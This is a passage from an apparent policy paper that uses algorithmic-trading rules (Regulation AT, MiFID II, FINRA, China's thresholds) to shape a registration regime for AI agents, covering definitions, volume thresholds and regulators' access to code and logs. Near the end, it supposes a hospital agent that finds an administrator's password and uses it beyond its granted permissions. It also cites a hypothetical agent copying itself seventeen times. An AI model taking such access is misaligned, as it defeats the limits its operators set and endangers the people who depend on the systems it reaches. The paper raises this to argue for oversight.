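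These users would have needed to register only if they traded by algorithm, but the definition of algorithmic trading was so broad that a routing feature in their software might have been enough. A company that used futures only to protect itself against price changes could have become a "floor trader" because of the software its broker had given it.

Another commenter thought the same words would cover nobody, since brokers already had to apply risk controls to their customers' automated orders. Commenters also disagreed about how to fix the definition. Bloomberg and Trading Technologies wanted to exempt software that a broker provided, while CME preferred to exempt any order that passed through controls run by the clearing broker. Better Markets wanted the CFTC to consider whether a trader had placed its computers next to the exchange's.

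In 2016 the CFTC dropped the word "routed". Every electronic order would count as direct unless an unaffiliated person had given it to a broker in speech or writing and the broker had then submitted it. A farmer who telephoned an order to a broker would not have direct access, but one who entered it in Bloomberg's software would, even if the broker controlled the limits. The CFTC did not name any type of connection in the definition because it expected technology to change.

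This made the rule clearer, but almost everyone now counted as having direct access. The definition no longer distinguished the traders who mattered, and the CFTC used a new volume test to identify them instead. Lawmakers would face a similar choice with AI agents. If a law applies only to agents that use a particular interface, as S. 5051 would, providers can look for another way to connect. If it covers every electronic connection, it needs some other way to exclude harmless agents.

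### When a person approves some steps

Suppose an office agent chooses a supplier, agrees a price of €4,000 and prepares the payment, and a manager then clicks "approve". The CFTC's approach would still treat this purchase as automated, because the manager did not enter every detail. ESMA, which disregards a trader's approval, would also treat it as automated. FINRA might not, because its rule is aimed at systems that work without "material intervention by any person" and leaves out many partly automated strategies.

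The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade their own money, asked FINRA to include partly automated strategies because they could cause the same problems. FINRA preferred to gain experience with a narrower rule first. The CFTC considered broadening its own proposal to include orders that an algorithm suggested and a person typed in.

If the law defines an agent as software that acts without a person approving each step, a provider can escape registration by adding an "approve" button to every step. Such approvals can involve very little review. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called human review of trading by AI agents unrealistic because of the speed involved.

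The CFTC's test would be too strict for office software. If a person writes an e-mail and a program corrects one word, the person has not entered every detail. A better rule would cover software that can act on other systems, and treat human approval as a safeguard that may reduce the provider's duties. To qualify for lighter duties, a provider would have to show that people had the time and information to refuse approval, and that they sometimes did.

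### Tools, sub-agents and internal systems

Under FINRA's rule, a program that recommends investments counts as an algorithmic trading strategy only if it can also turn its recommendations into orders, either directly or through a linked router. The same distinction works fairly well for AI. A chatbot that suggests flights is a tool, but it becomes an agent once a user connects it to a payment account and lets it book.

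Different companies may supply the parts, which makes it difficult to decide who should register. In June 2026 the broker ThinkMarkets released a plug-in through which ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can operate a customer's trading account. Adoni reports that most people use it for research, though a growing number of trades come from it. The same software is therefore a tool for some customers and an agent for others. ThinkMarkets is probably the best company to register, because it built the connection that lets the model trade and can switch that connection off.

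Agents can also give work to other agents. In an example from Aldridge and colleagues, one agent analyses the market, another trades, and a third supervises them. Requiring a separate entry for each agent would encourage providers to combine them into one large program, which might be harder to inspect. A single entry for the whole system makes more sense if one company runs it.

When several companies are involved, someone has to be responsible for the result. Under ESMA's briefing, a firm that carries out orders created by another company's algorithm counts as trading by algorithm and must comply with the detailed EU rules, although the other company may have duties too. The law firm CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice. For AI agents, the company that accepts the user's instructions could be responsible for the sub-agents it chooses, so that the user would not have to pursue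 several companies over one failed booking.

Trading rules do not exempt software just because a firm keeps it in-house. Many trading firms never sell their algorithms, but the orders those algorithms place still reach a public market. An agent register could likewise cover an internal agent that can affect outsiders. Case B belongs on such a register because patients depend on the hospital's network, even though no customer uses the agent.

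The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a good test of any exemption for internal systems. If an agent used only in-house can affect another company's systems, the fact that outsiders cannot buy it is a poor reason to leave it off the register.

### Is a retail investor's AI agent already covered?

Robinhood introduced accounts for customers' AI agents in July 2026. Within a month, at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users had shown interest in them, according to Adoni. Suppose one of these users tells an agent to invest $5,000 in shares and lets it decide what to buy and when.

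In the EU, the activity would probably count as algorithmic trading, because the agent chooses details of the orders. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer quoted by Adoni, thinks some agents could fall under the existing rules for this reason. But most of the duties apply to investment firms and members of exchanges, and a private person who invests through a broker is normally neither. The broker might be responsible, because ESMA's view is that a firm can be trading by algorithm when it carries out someone else's automated orders, but it is unclear whether ESMA had retail customers in mind.

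In the US, FINRA's rule applies to people who work for its member firms, so neither the customer nor the AI company's engineers would have to register under it. Futures may be different. Scopino thought that a company selling software that trades futures for its users, or advises them on those trades, was probably already a commodity trading advisor, a role that can require registration with the CFTC. He was less sure about a company that supplied only one component of a trading system, which is roughly what an AI developer does when a broker connects the developer's model to the broker's platform.

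Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and what the agents do. Such a term may determine whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but it does not determine which rules the broker must follow. ESMA says firms cannot transfer their regulatory responsibility to a supplier by contract.

Existing law therefore covers some of the companies around the agent better than it covers the agent's owner. This is reasonable for small investors, who could hardly run a compliance department. But it may miss the risk that many of them rely on the same model. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect AI agents, nine allow Claude. If thousands of agents run on one model and react to news in the same way, regulators who supervise each broker separately will not see how much the agents depend on that model.

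### Classifying the two cases

Neither case involves trading on a financial market, so none of these definitions applies literally. The table replaces "order" with "purchase" in case A and with "change to the network" in case B.

| Definition | Case A: shopping agents | Case B: hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC, algorithmic trading | Covered, because the software chooses the product, shop or price | Covered, unless a person enters every change in full |
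| MiFID II, as ESMA reads it | Covered | Covered even if a person approves each change, but exempt if it only forwards messages |
| FINRA, algorithmic trading strategy | Covered if users do not review purchases | Probably exempt if a person properly reviews each change |
| CFTC, direct access in 2015 | Unclear if a payment company checks the purchase first | Direct, because no other company stands between the agent and the network |
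| CFTC, direct access in 2016 | Direct | Direct |

Case A meets nearly every definition, and S. 5051 would also cover it if the agents shop on large platforms. Case B could do more damage but is less likely to be covered. It is less certain to meet the other definitions, and it would fall outside S. 5051 because a hospital network is not a large consumer platform.

A broader definition would cover case B, but it would also cover an agent that renames holiday photographs on a home computer. Both decide what to do and act on another system. They differ in their rights and in who depends on the result, but none of the trading definitions includes either factor. The volume test the CFTC added in 2016 would not help either, because the shopping agents make 7,500 times as many requests as the hospital's.

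## Setting the threshold

Once almost every electronic trader counted as having direct access, the CFTC needed a numerical threshold to separate the traders it wanted to register from the rest.

### From 420 firms to 120

The CFTC considered its 2015 estimate of 420 AT Persons the top of the likely range, but exchanges and trade bodies expected thousands.

The CFTC found these comments persuasive and added a volume test. An algorithmic trader would become an AT Person only if it traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. It would have to count its own trades and its customers' trades, in every product, on the electronic systems of all US futures exchanges. The test would also apply to firms already registered for other reasons.

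The CFTC used exchanges' trading records from the first half of 2016 to estimate how many firms would qualify. About 120 firms averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day across exchanges, over 70 percent fewer than the first estimate. The true number might have been somewhat higher, because some records named the broker instead of the firm behind the trade.

Counting trades was a better basis than the 2015 definitions, which people interpreted differently. But the CFTC gave fuller reasons for counting trades than for setting the threshold at 20,000 rather than 10,000 or 40,000. It wanted to cover the larger firms without "large swaths" of others, and apparently thought it could defend covering 120 firms.

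Some commenters did not want a numerical threshold. AIMA thought the CFTC should fix its definition of algorithmic trading instead. Better Markets supported a threshold and suggested that brokers do the measuring, since they already have to know their customers.

### Why the CFTC counted completed trades

The CFTC also looked at the tests ESMA had proposed for identifying high-frequency traders, which used the number of messages a firm sent each day and how long its orders stayed on the market. These tests mainly pick out fast firms, but the CFTC wanted to identify large ones, whatever their strategy. It thought completed trades mattered most to how a market sets prices and transfers risk. For example, a wheat farmer who offers a futures contract is still exposed to a fall in the price until somebody buys it. Trades were also easy for firms to count and for the CFTC to check.

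A test based on completed trades would miss the harm that unfilled orders can do. It would have excluded nearly everything Navinder Sarao's program did on the day of the Flash Crash, although his other trading might have put him over the threshold. It would also have missed the growth in messages during the Eurodollar surge of 2019.

Averaging over six months creates another gap because it hides rare, very large trades. The CFTC wanted to smooth out seasonal trading and the busy periods when traders move from an expiring contract to the next one. But the program that sold 75,000 E-minis in May 2010 would have added only about 600 contracts a day to the seller's average over the roughly 125 trading days in half a year. The CFTC saw the problem and asked whether it should average only over the days a firm traded. A firm that sold 75,000 contracts in one day and made no other trades would then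 have been far above the threshold.

The CFTC kept the arithmetic simple by giving every contract the same weight. A Eurodollar contract, based on a $1 million deposit, counted the same as a contract for 5,000 bushels of corn.

### Joining, leaving and splitting up

The CFTC would have measured trading from January to June and from July to December. A firm that reached the threshold would have had 30 days after the end of the period to register and apply to join the National Futures Association, and 90 days to meet all the duties of an AT Person. For the first half of the year, these deadlines would have been 30 July and 28 September.

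A new firm could therefore start trading 50,000 contracts a day in January and not be subject to the testing rules for almost nine months. This seems backwards, because a new system is probably most likely to fail in its first few weeks.

A firm could leave only after two consecutive half-years below the threshold, so that firms near it would not keep joining and leaving.

Suppose three companies with the same owner each trade 15,000 contracts a day. Each is below the 20,000 threshold, but the rule for groups of companies counts their trading together, which comes to 45,000. If one registers, the other two still trade 30,000 between them, so a second must register as well. The third doesn't have to register because it trades only 15,000.

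The owner could choose to leave out the company with the least tested software. Requiring all three to register would prevent this, but the requirement would also apply to some very small companies.

The CFTC gave two examples of the splitting it would ban. In one, shell companies each stay below the threshold. In the other, a company stops trading partway through the year and hands over to a new one. The ban applied only if the purpose was to avoid registration, which is hard to prove because a firm can usually find another reason for setting up a company.

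### The EU's message rate

In the EU, a minimum rate of messages is one part of the definition of high-frequency trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) sets two limits in Article 19, and a firm has a high message rate if it reaches either:

- an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument, such as one company's shares, on a trading venue;
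- an average of at least four messages a second in all the instruments on a venue.

On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, two messages a second comes to 61,200 messages a day, and four a second comes to 122,400. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count, and a firm generally includes only those it sends to trade with its own money. A broker leaves out the messages of clients who use its direct electronic access. Firms can ask a venue for a monthly estimate of their rate, based on the previous 12 months.

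Because the EU test averages over such a long period, it finds firms that are usually fast but is of little use for finding programs that suddenly go wrong. The million or so orders that a Citigroup program sent by mistake in May 2021 average only about 0.13 a second over a year of trading.

Before the EU settled on these figures, ESMA had also considered using the median time that a firm's orders stayed on the market. FIA (2015) reports the objection that a firm could easily raise this median by adding some longer-lasting orders. Markus Ferber, who led the European Parliament's work on MiFID II, welcomed the message limits but warned that "if the calibration goes wrong, the regime will be undermined", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading*.

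ESMA (2021) later asked firms and exchanges whether the test was badly calibrated. About half of those who answered were broadly satisfied, including the exchanges' European federation, FESE (2021). Many critics thought the test included too many firms, and some wanted to exempt firms that were hedging their clients' business or quoting prices as market makers. But a couple wanted the test to include trading for clients, because a fast program is no safer when it trades a client's money.

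They also disagreed about whether to update the limits regularly. Some wanted measures such as connection speed, which the authorities would adjust regularly using data from exchanges. Others thought changing limits would leave firms unsure whether they needed authorisation. ESMA had wondered whether a fixed rate would still make sense as trading got faster, but it did not find enough reason to change the figures.

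### China's thresholds

China's rules on program trading, its term for algorithmic trading, are newer. The national rules for shares took effect in October 2024, and the detailed rules of the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges followed in July 2025. *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* (Yang, 2026) describes the reporting requirements. Investors must report their account, capital, borrowing, strategy and software before they start program trading, and in the stock market they must report important changes within five trading days.

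An account counts as high-frequency if it sends more than 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or more than 20,000 in a day. The one-second limit applies to the peak rate, so a program that malfunctions for ten seconds can exceed it. The daily limit is also fairly low, since it averages about 1.4 orders or cancellations a second over Shanghai's four-hour main trading session.

Investors who trade through Hong Kong follow the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Instructions for the SSE Program Trading Reporting Form*, which give several separate reasons for having to report. A program trader must do so if:

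- a computer decides every main detail of its orders, including the timing;
- it places ten or more orders within one second at least ten times in a day;
- it trades an average of at least 50 Shanghai stocks a day and turns over its holdings at a rate of at least 30 times a year;
- it uses software that it developed itself or had customised.

The exchange can add other cases. The test for home-made software is unusual because it does not depend on volume. It makes some sense, since faults are less likely to have been found in a program with one user than in one that hundreds of firms use.

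On the form, the investor also gives the highest number of orders per second and per day that it has reached or expects to reach. An investor that enters at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day must normally give the location of its server and upload a test report and a plan for system failures. Some fund managers that only split large orders into smaller ones are exempt from these extra requirements. By asking for a forecast, the exchange avoids the nine-month gap in the CFTC's plan.

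In the futures market, a client counts as a program trader if it places ten or more orders within a second on at least ten occasions in a day. Yang notes that the market's standard for high-frequency trading exists only as verbal guidance. Verbal guidance is a poor way to set a threshold because firms cannot easily check themselves against it.

China's limits are also meant partly to make trading fairer. Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025) reports the Shanghai exchange's concern that fast institutions have substantial advantages over small investors. A limit chosen partly for fairness may not be the best one for preventing accidents. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

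### Objections to any number

Some commenters on Regulation AT argued that even a small trader could cause harm. They were right, because a small firm's program can repeat an order 10,000 times as easily as a large firm's. The CFTC replied that its basic controls would cover everyone. Exchanges would check all electronic orders, and brokers would check those from traders below the threshold. Only traders above the threshold would have the more expensive duties, such as testing software and keeping extra records.

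This is a good answer for futures. If a small trader's program tried to sell 50,000 contracts by mistake, the broker's size limit should stop the order whether or not the trader was registered. The answer is weaker for faults that only a test would reveal, such as a program sending thousands of orders that are each within the size limit.

Other commenters called any number arbitrary. A firm that trades 20,100 contracts a day is hardly more dangerous than one that trades 19,900, but the same could be said of any numerical limit. The objection matters more when duties increase sharply at the threshold, and tiers can make that increase more gradual. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration for AI agents. The lowest only assigns an identifier, while the highest requires a surety bond, which guarantees a payment if the agent causes a loss. The proposal uses legal protections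 to encourage people to register, so it relies less on a compulsory threshold.

The third objection was that firms would game the threshold. If a firm stays below 20,000 contracts by trading less, it also poses less risk to the market, so the CFTC would have little reason to object. Splitting a business into several companies lowers each one's count without reducing the risk, so the CFTC was right to concentrate on that.

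The CFTC's argument about basic controls does not transfer well to AI agents, because most agents act on systems directly, without a broker or exchange in between. A law on agents would therefore have to place the basic duties on providers of every size. These duties might include a spending limit and a reliable way to stop the agent.

### The trading tests applied to the two cases

If each of the 60,000 daily purchases in case A counts as a contract, the shopping agents are at three times the CFTC's threshold. The hospital's agent in case B makes 200 requests a day, so it would be far below the threshold even if every request changed something on the network.

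Case A averages about 17 requests a second, while the hospital's agent makes one roughly every seven minutes. But the EU test measures each venue separately, so if the shopping agents spread their requests evenly over ten shops, each shop receives about 1.7 a second, which is below both EU limits.

China's test depends even more on who counts as the account holder. If the provider does, the agents' 1.5 million requests a day are 75 times the limit. If each of the 200,000 users does, the average is 7.5 requests a day, and hardly anyone would come close to the limit.

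Case A could therefore meet all three tests or only the CFTC's, depending on whose requests the law counts together. Case B meets none of them, and India's order-rate limit would not cover it either. The 50-million-customer threshold in S. 5051 does not help, because it measures the platform rather than the agent.

### Why volume is a weaker guide for agents

Futures contracts are standardized products. They differ in value, but a firm that trades 20,000 a day is a large presence in the market, and a fault in its software is likely to affect many other traders. An AI agent's requests are not standardized in this way, since a single request might check the price of printer ink or delete a hospital's patient records.

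A provider can also change the number of requests without changing what its agent does. For example, one command can run a script that alters 5,000 user accounts, whereas a trader cannot make 5,000 contracts count as one.

Counting the agents themselves is no easier. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. In their opening example, set in 2030, a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and it is unclear whether there is one agent or eighteen. They also cite Kimi K2.5, an existing model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A provider could easily stay below a limit on the number of agents by combining them, or exceed it by accident when demand is high.

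This makes splitting harder to address than it was for the CFTC, which could add up the trades of companies with the same owner. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. An authority could then add up what each owner's companies did. Even without such companies, the law could consider everything a provider's agents can do together, however many agents there are.

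The authority would also struggle to check the count, because perhaps only the provider has a complete log of what its agents did.

High volume can even make a fault easier to find. A provider that handles 60,000 purchases a day will probably hear about a bad update within hours. But if the hospital's agent resets the network's access rights once a year, a mistake in that step may go unnoticed until the day of the reset.

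### Other things to measure

The table compares volume with five other measures.

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1.5 million | 200 | Gives trivial and dangerous actions the same weight |
| Permissions held | Can spend users' money | Can change or switch off the whole network | Depends on an honest and complete list |
| Money at risk | Small for each user, large in total | No budget | Misses harm that is not financial |
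| Number of users | 200,000 | One hospital | Leaves out people who depend on the agent without using it |
| Ability to create further agents | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Includes many harmless programs |
| Capability of the model | Could be identical to case B | Could be identical to case A | Ignores what the agent can reach |

Permissions are the best single measure for a case like the hospital's. *Recursive Governance* (2026) offers one way to score them, rating an agent's possible impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. An agent that only looks up information scores 1 for impact, while one that can change a trading system without a person confirming scores 10. The calculation also includes the severity of the agent's available tools, regardless of how often it uses them. The hospital's agent would probably score near the top.

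The business unit that runs the agent assigns its impact score, and a senior risk officer countersigns it. If a high score meant the agent had to be registered, both would have a reason to choose a lower one. They would have less discretion if the law instead listed specific permissions that require registration, such as the right to create administrator accounts.

Money at risk is easier to measure where software enforces a limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends automatic limits on an agent's budget, access to data and rate of requests, because users who face thousands of approval prompts start approving them without thinking. A register could use the same budgets to measure the money at risk. If every user in case A allowed $150 a week, the agents together could spend $30 million a week. An error that affected all of them would be serious, even though no user could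 lose much.

An agent's ability to create other agents matters because one mistake can spread through all of them. But a harmless research tool may also use sub-agents to read several websites at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating a chain of agents oversee the whole chain. A threshold could apply the same principle by counting sub-agents' permissions as those of the agent that created them.

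Model capability is easier to justify as a threshold for registering models than for registering agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a proposal she made with two colleagues in 2023 to require developers to register any model larger than GPT-4, then the largest available, and disclose what they knew about it. They based the threshold on the limits of the government's knowledge rather than on where danger began. They expected to move it, and a threshold at GPT-4 would cover a great many models today.

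An agent's risk depends only partly on its model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds capability benchmarks insufficient and recommends also measuring how much an agent involves its user. A cheap, outdated model with administrator rights can delete a database, and may be more likely than a better one to do so by mistake.

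### A two-part test

No single measure covers both cases, so a threshold could have two parts, either of which would require registration:

1. **Power:** the agent can, without meaningful human approval, do something that could seriously harm outsiders and that nobody could quickly undo.
2. **Scale:** a provider's agents together have more than 100,000 users, or can spend more than $10 million a month.

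The power test has no minimum volume. The law would list the permissions that count, such as administrator rights over a network that patients depend on, control of industrial equipment, or the ability to give such rights to other agents. The deployer would register, because it grants the permissions. The test should also consider whether an agent's actions can be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and attempts to restore an earlier state may not work after an irreversible action.

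The scale test would apply to providers and add up the agents of all companies under common ownership. It would use forecasts, an approach borrowed from China, so a provider that expected to cross the threshold within six months would register before launch. The figures above are only placeholders. The CFTC could test its threshold on real trading records, but no authority has similar records for agents. A regulator could begin with a short notification from every commercial provider, collect figures for six months, and then choose a threshold that leaves no more registrants than its staff can supervise.

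The table applies the test to the two cases and four others.

| Agent | Who registers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents in case A | The provider | More than 100,000 users |
| Hospital agent in case B | The hospital | Administrator rights over a network that patients depend on |
| Agent that controls a small town's water pumps | The water company | Serious harm is possible, even with few requests |
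| Student's shopping agent with twenty users | Nobody | Few users and small sums |
| Agent that renames photographs on a home computer | Nobody | It can affect only its owner's files |
| Agents from 300 providers with 50,000 users each, all on one model | Nobody | Each provider is below the line |

Leaving out the 300 providers is a serious gap, because a fault in the model they share could affect 15 million people at once. Lowering the threshold would bring in hundreds of small companies, but would help only if they also had to name the model they use. Registering the model itself would deal with the problem more directly.

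People will also argue about what counts as serious harm under the power test. Nobody can take back an e-mail once the recipient has read it, but most e-mails do no damage. An agent that can write to one supplier should probably stay off the register, while one that can send safety instructions to every customer of a gas company should be on it. Regulators would have to publish examples and revise the list of permissions as agents take on new work.

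An agent's formal permissions may also differ from what it can reach. If the hospital let its agent read only the appointment calendar, it would not have to register the agent. But the agent might find an administrator's password in a file on the same computer and use it. The test should therefore include any access the agent could easily obtain, although many hospitals would find that access hard to identify.

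## Deciding what the authority may inspect: source code, model weights and logs

A register shows an authority who is responsible for an agent. To check that an entry is accurate, or to find out why an agent did damage, officials need to see documents, records of the agent's actions or the software itself. The CFTC planned to make trading firms keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, where officials could read it. This became one of the most disputed parts of Regulation AT.

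### The source code repository of 2015

The 2015 proposal would have required each AT Person to keep a "source code repository" with a copy of all the code it used in live trading. The repository would also have included a history of important changes, recording who made each one, when and why. At Knight Capital, investigators could have used such a history to learn who moved Power Peg's counter in 2005, and for what purpose.

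The repository came under Regulation 1.31, the CFTC's general rule on business records. LexBlog quotes its requirement that records be "open to inspection by any representative of the Commission" or of the Department of Justice. A CFTC employee could therefore have asked for a firm's code as easily as for its trading records, without a vote by the commissioners or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

The CFTC later wrote that some commenters had misread the clause, because it had never intended firms to send in their code regularly or store it in a central database. That correction was fair, but the clause did let staff demand code whenever they wanted it, as some people had feared.

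### What a subpoena adds

A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence. Unlike a search warrant, it does not need a judge's prior approval, though at the CFTC it needs the commissioners'. It protects a firm mainly after it is issued, when the firm can dispute how much the CFTC wants, how soon and in what form, or claim a legal privilege. If the firm still refuses, the CFTC has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

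Suppose wheat futures jump for ten minutes and the CFTC demands five years of code for every program a firm runs. The firm could ask a judge to limit the demand to the version of its wheat program that it ran that day. Under the 2015 clause, it would have had no set procedure for objecting, and refusing might itself have broken the record-keeping rules.

The *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) argues that subpoenas are no great burden on the CFTC, because courts only require the information to be "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within the agency's powers. This low standard also means that the subpoena requirement Giancarlo was defending offers fairly modest protection.

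### The objections

Source code is usually a trading firm's most valuable asset and most closely guarded secret, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Giancarlo thought it quite different from the trading records that staff could already inspect, which show only what a firm has done. Code also shows what the firm will do next. A rival who knew that a program always sells after a certain fall in price could sell just before the program does.

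Massad replied that firms change their code all the time, so the CFTC would look at what a program had done in the past. This is only partly reassuring, because yesterday's version of a program may differ from today's by just a few lines.

Firms also doubted that the CFTC could keep their code safe. Giancarlo's statement repeats two examples from the *Financial Times*. In 2011 Senator Bernie Sanders released confidential CFTC data that identified traders with large oil and gas positions. In 2012 CME Group alleged that CFTC economists had published reports revealing individual customers' positions. An official could also read a firm's code and later take a job with its competitor. Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, which represents high-frequency traders, was particularly worried that the CFTC could show code to outside consultants. In *A “Source” of Serious Concern*, he pointed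 out that the National Security Agency had lost secret documents despite a budget of $10.5 billion, and that the CFTC's budget was $322 million.

The CFTC had obtained source code many times in enforcement cases, and Massad replied that there had been no breaches. That record is better evidence about source code than leaks from other agencies, though the CFTC would have become a more attractive target if it had collected code more often.

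The constitutional objection concerned the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Giancarlo made the same point about source code. The Court allows exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but it is uncertain whether futures trading is one of them. No court ruled on the CFTC's clause.

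Giancarlo also feared that other regulators would copy the CFTC. The Federal Communications Commission might demand the code for Apple's iPhone, for example, or the Department of Transportation the code that steers Tesla's cars. The US government had opposed Chinese rules that would have made American technology firms hand over their code, and he thought the CFTC's plan would undermine that opposition. He was partly right that others would follow. The EU has since given some authorities the power to inspect the source code of AI systems, though on much stricter conditions than the CFTC proposed in 2015.

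The most practical objection was that investigators can learn little from code alone. Suppose a program sells whenever the price falls by 2 percent within a minute. An investigator can find that rule in the code, but needs the program's activity log to discover that it sold because a faulty data feed reported a fall that never happened. Participants at the CFTC's roundtable in June 2016 suggested that logs could show whether market data, a changed setting or part of the code had triggered a trade. Others doubted that the CFTC had the staff to understand the code.

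### The CFTC's case for keeping code within reach

Better Markets called the source code clause "the most important and effective provision in the proposed rule". It thought regulators could not work out how a manipulative algorithm functioned from market data alone. This argument is strongest when the offence depends on intent. Sarao's orders looked much like those of a trader who had changed his mind thousands of times, but a program's code can show that it was designed to cancel its orders.

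At the CFTC's meeting on 4 November 2016, Massad compared an algorithmic trader with a floor trader. He said that if a floor trader's orders looked odd, staff could ask to see his trading records, including e-mails that described his strategy, without a vote by the commissioners. Massad did not see why a trader should have more protection for having written the same strategy in code.

The CFTC's argument for preserving code was stronger still, because a firm that overwrites an old version may destroy evidence before anyone knows there is something to investigate. Some critics accepted this. The Managed Funds Association objected to a repository but supported a duty to keep code and a history of changes, and AIMA supported internal repositories. A rule that required firms to preserve code, but let the CFTC obtain it only by subpoena, would probably have met much less resistance.

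The CFTC's case for easier access to source code was weaker. Vince McGonagle, who ran its Division of Market Oversight, told the commissioners that his staff had never asked for it. The Division of Enforcement had obtained it several times, by subpoena. The CFTC therefore had no example of a market investigation that had failed because staff could not get code quickly enough.

### The special call

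The 2016 revision took source code out of the general record-keeping rule. Firms would have had to keep their code, the history of changes to it, and their systems' logs, all for five years. The definition of code included settings and instructions built into computer chips. It left out general software such as Microsoft Excel, because one commenter had wondered whether a trader who wrote an algorithm in a spreadsheet would have to produce Microsoft's code.

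The rule on logs had a large gap because it required firms to keep change histories and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business. A firm whose program kept no log would not have had to start one. The CFTC expected most firms to have detailed logs because exchanges already required traders with direct access to keep audit trails.

Staff could obtain the records by subpoena or by "special call", a demand for information that did not require a formal investigation. The Division of Enforcement would use a subpoena when it suspected a violation, and the Division of Market Oversight could use a special call. The commissioners would have to approve each special call for code or logs. Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* quotes Massad as calling this "a significant departure from our standard practice", since staff could normally ask for required records without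 approval.

The revision also cited existing laws against disclosing trade secrets, with penalties up to imprisonment. It mentioned several ways to protect the code, such as inspecting it at the firm's office or on computers without a network connection, but required none of them.

Giancarlo disagreed in his *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016). He argued that a special call would be no faster, because a subpoena already needed a vote by the commissioners, and that the main difference was that the owner would lose the chance to object. He also found nothing to stop Market Oversight from passing the code to Enforcement, which could then avoid the subpoena process.

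He wanted the rule itself to commit the CFTC to inspecting code only at the owner's premises or on offline computers, and to returning it afterwards. McGonagle agreed at the meeting that additional restrictions could make sense. Massad preferred to decide case by case, because a firm that hosted an inspection might work out what officials were looking for. This is a good reason not to hold every inspection at the firm's office, but it does not explain why the CFTC could not promise to return or delete the code.

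Massad's best argument for the special call was that a subpoena implies wrongdoing. Market staff often just want to understand an unusual event, and an innocent firm might prefer a request that doesn't make it look like a suspect. Critics wanted a check from outside the agency. The CFTC could have provided one and kept this advantage by letting firms challenge a special call in court before complying, but the only check it added was a vote inside the agency.

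Software bought from suppliers raised a further problem, because an AT Person would have had to make sure that the CFTC could obtain the code even if the supplier refused to release it. Trading Technologies, one such supplier, told the roundtable that it did not give customers its source code. AIMA had warned that suppliers might stop serving AT Persons if the CFTC made them disclose their code.

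FIA immediately rejected the compromise, saying the plan would allow "an unacceptable level of access" (Markets Media, *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*, 2016). When Massad announced in January 2017 that he was leaving, WatersTechnology's *The Death Knell Sounds for Reg AT's Source-Code Provision* predicted trouble for the clause, and perhaps for the whole rule. The CFTC never adopted the clause or the rule.

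### The bills in Congress

That same month, the House of Representatives considered H.R. 238, a bill to renew the CFTC's authority and funding. Sean Duffy, a Republican, and David Scott, a Democrat, proposed a one-sentence addition, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115-2* (2017). It would have barred the CFTC from compelling anyone to produce "algorithmic trading source code or similar intellectual property" unless it first issued a subpoena. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses a House Bill that May Shake Up CFTC Rulemaking* (2017), the bill would have ruled out the special call for source code.

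The House passed H.R. 238 on 12 January 2017, but LegiScan's *US HB238* (2017) records that it died in a Senate committee. Duffy then proposed a similar limit for the SEC. Proskauer's *US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability to Obtain Algorithmic* explains that this would have stopped the SEC from demanding code during routine examinations or in the early stages of an investigation. The House approved this too in 2018, as part of a larger bill, by 271 votes to 145 (Bloomberg, *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*), but it did not become law.

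Financial Advisor's *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder for SEC to Obtain Trading* quotes opponents who argued that the SEC had to be able to reconstruct how algorithms placed their orders. This is a good argument for access to logs, but a weaker one for access to code.

A newer bill, H.R. 8125 of March 2026, would leave more of the details to the CFTC. Rep. Rouzer's office says the agency would have to define when it may ask for confidential information and set security rules, including limits on which employees can see the information. Those security rules would address the worry about leaks, which a subpoena requirement does little to solve.

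### What European authorities can ask for

Article 17(2) of MiFID II lets a firm's home authority ask the firm to describe its trading strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and how it tests them. The authority can ask for this regularly or after a particular event, and can request further information at any time. High-frequency firms must also keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and produce it on request.

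The article does not mention source code, but an authority could probably still obtain it in a serious case, because MiFID II separately gives authorities access to any relevant document or data. Most inquiries can begin without it. RTS 6 also requires firms to record every material software change, including who made it and who approved it, which is close to the change history the CFTC wanted.

An authority that relies on descriptions should compare some of them with logs or test results, because descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. Knight's account of its controls was wrong in places, and some of the British firms the FCA reviewed in 2025 left out parts of their self-assessments.

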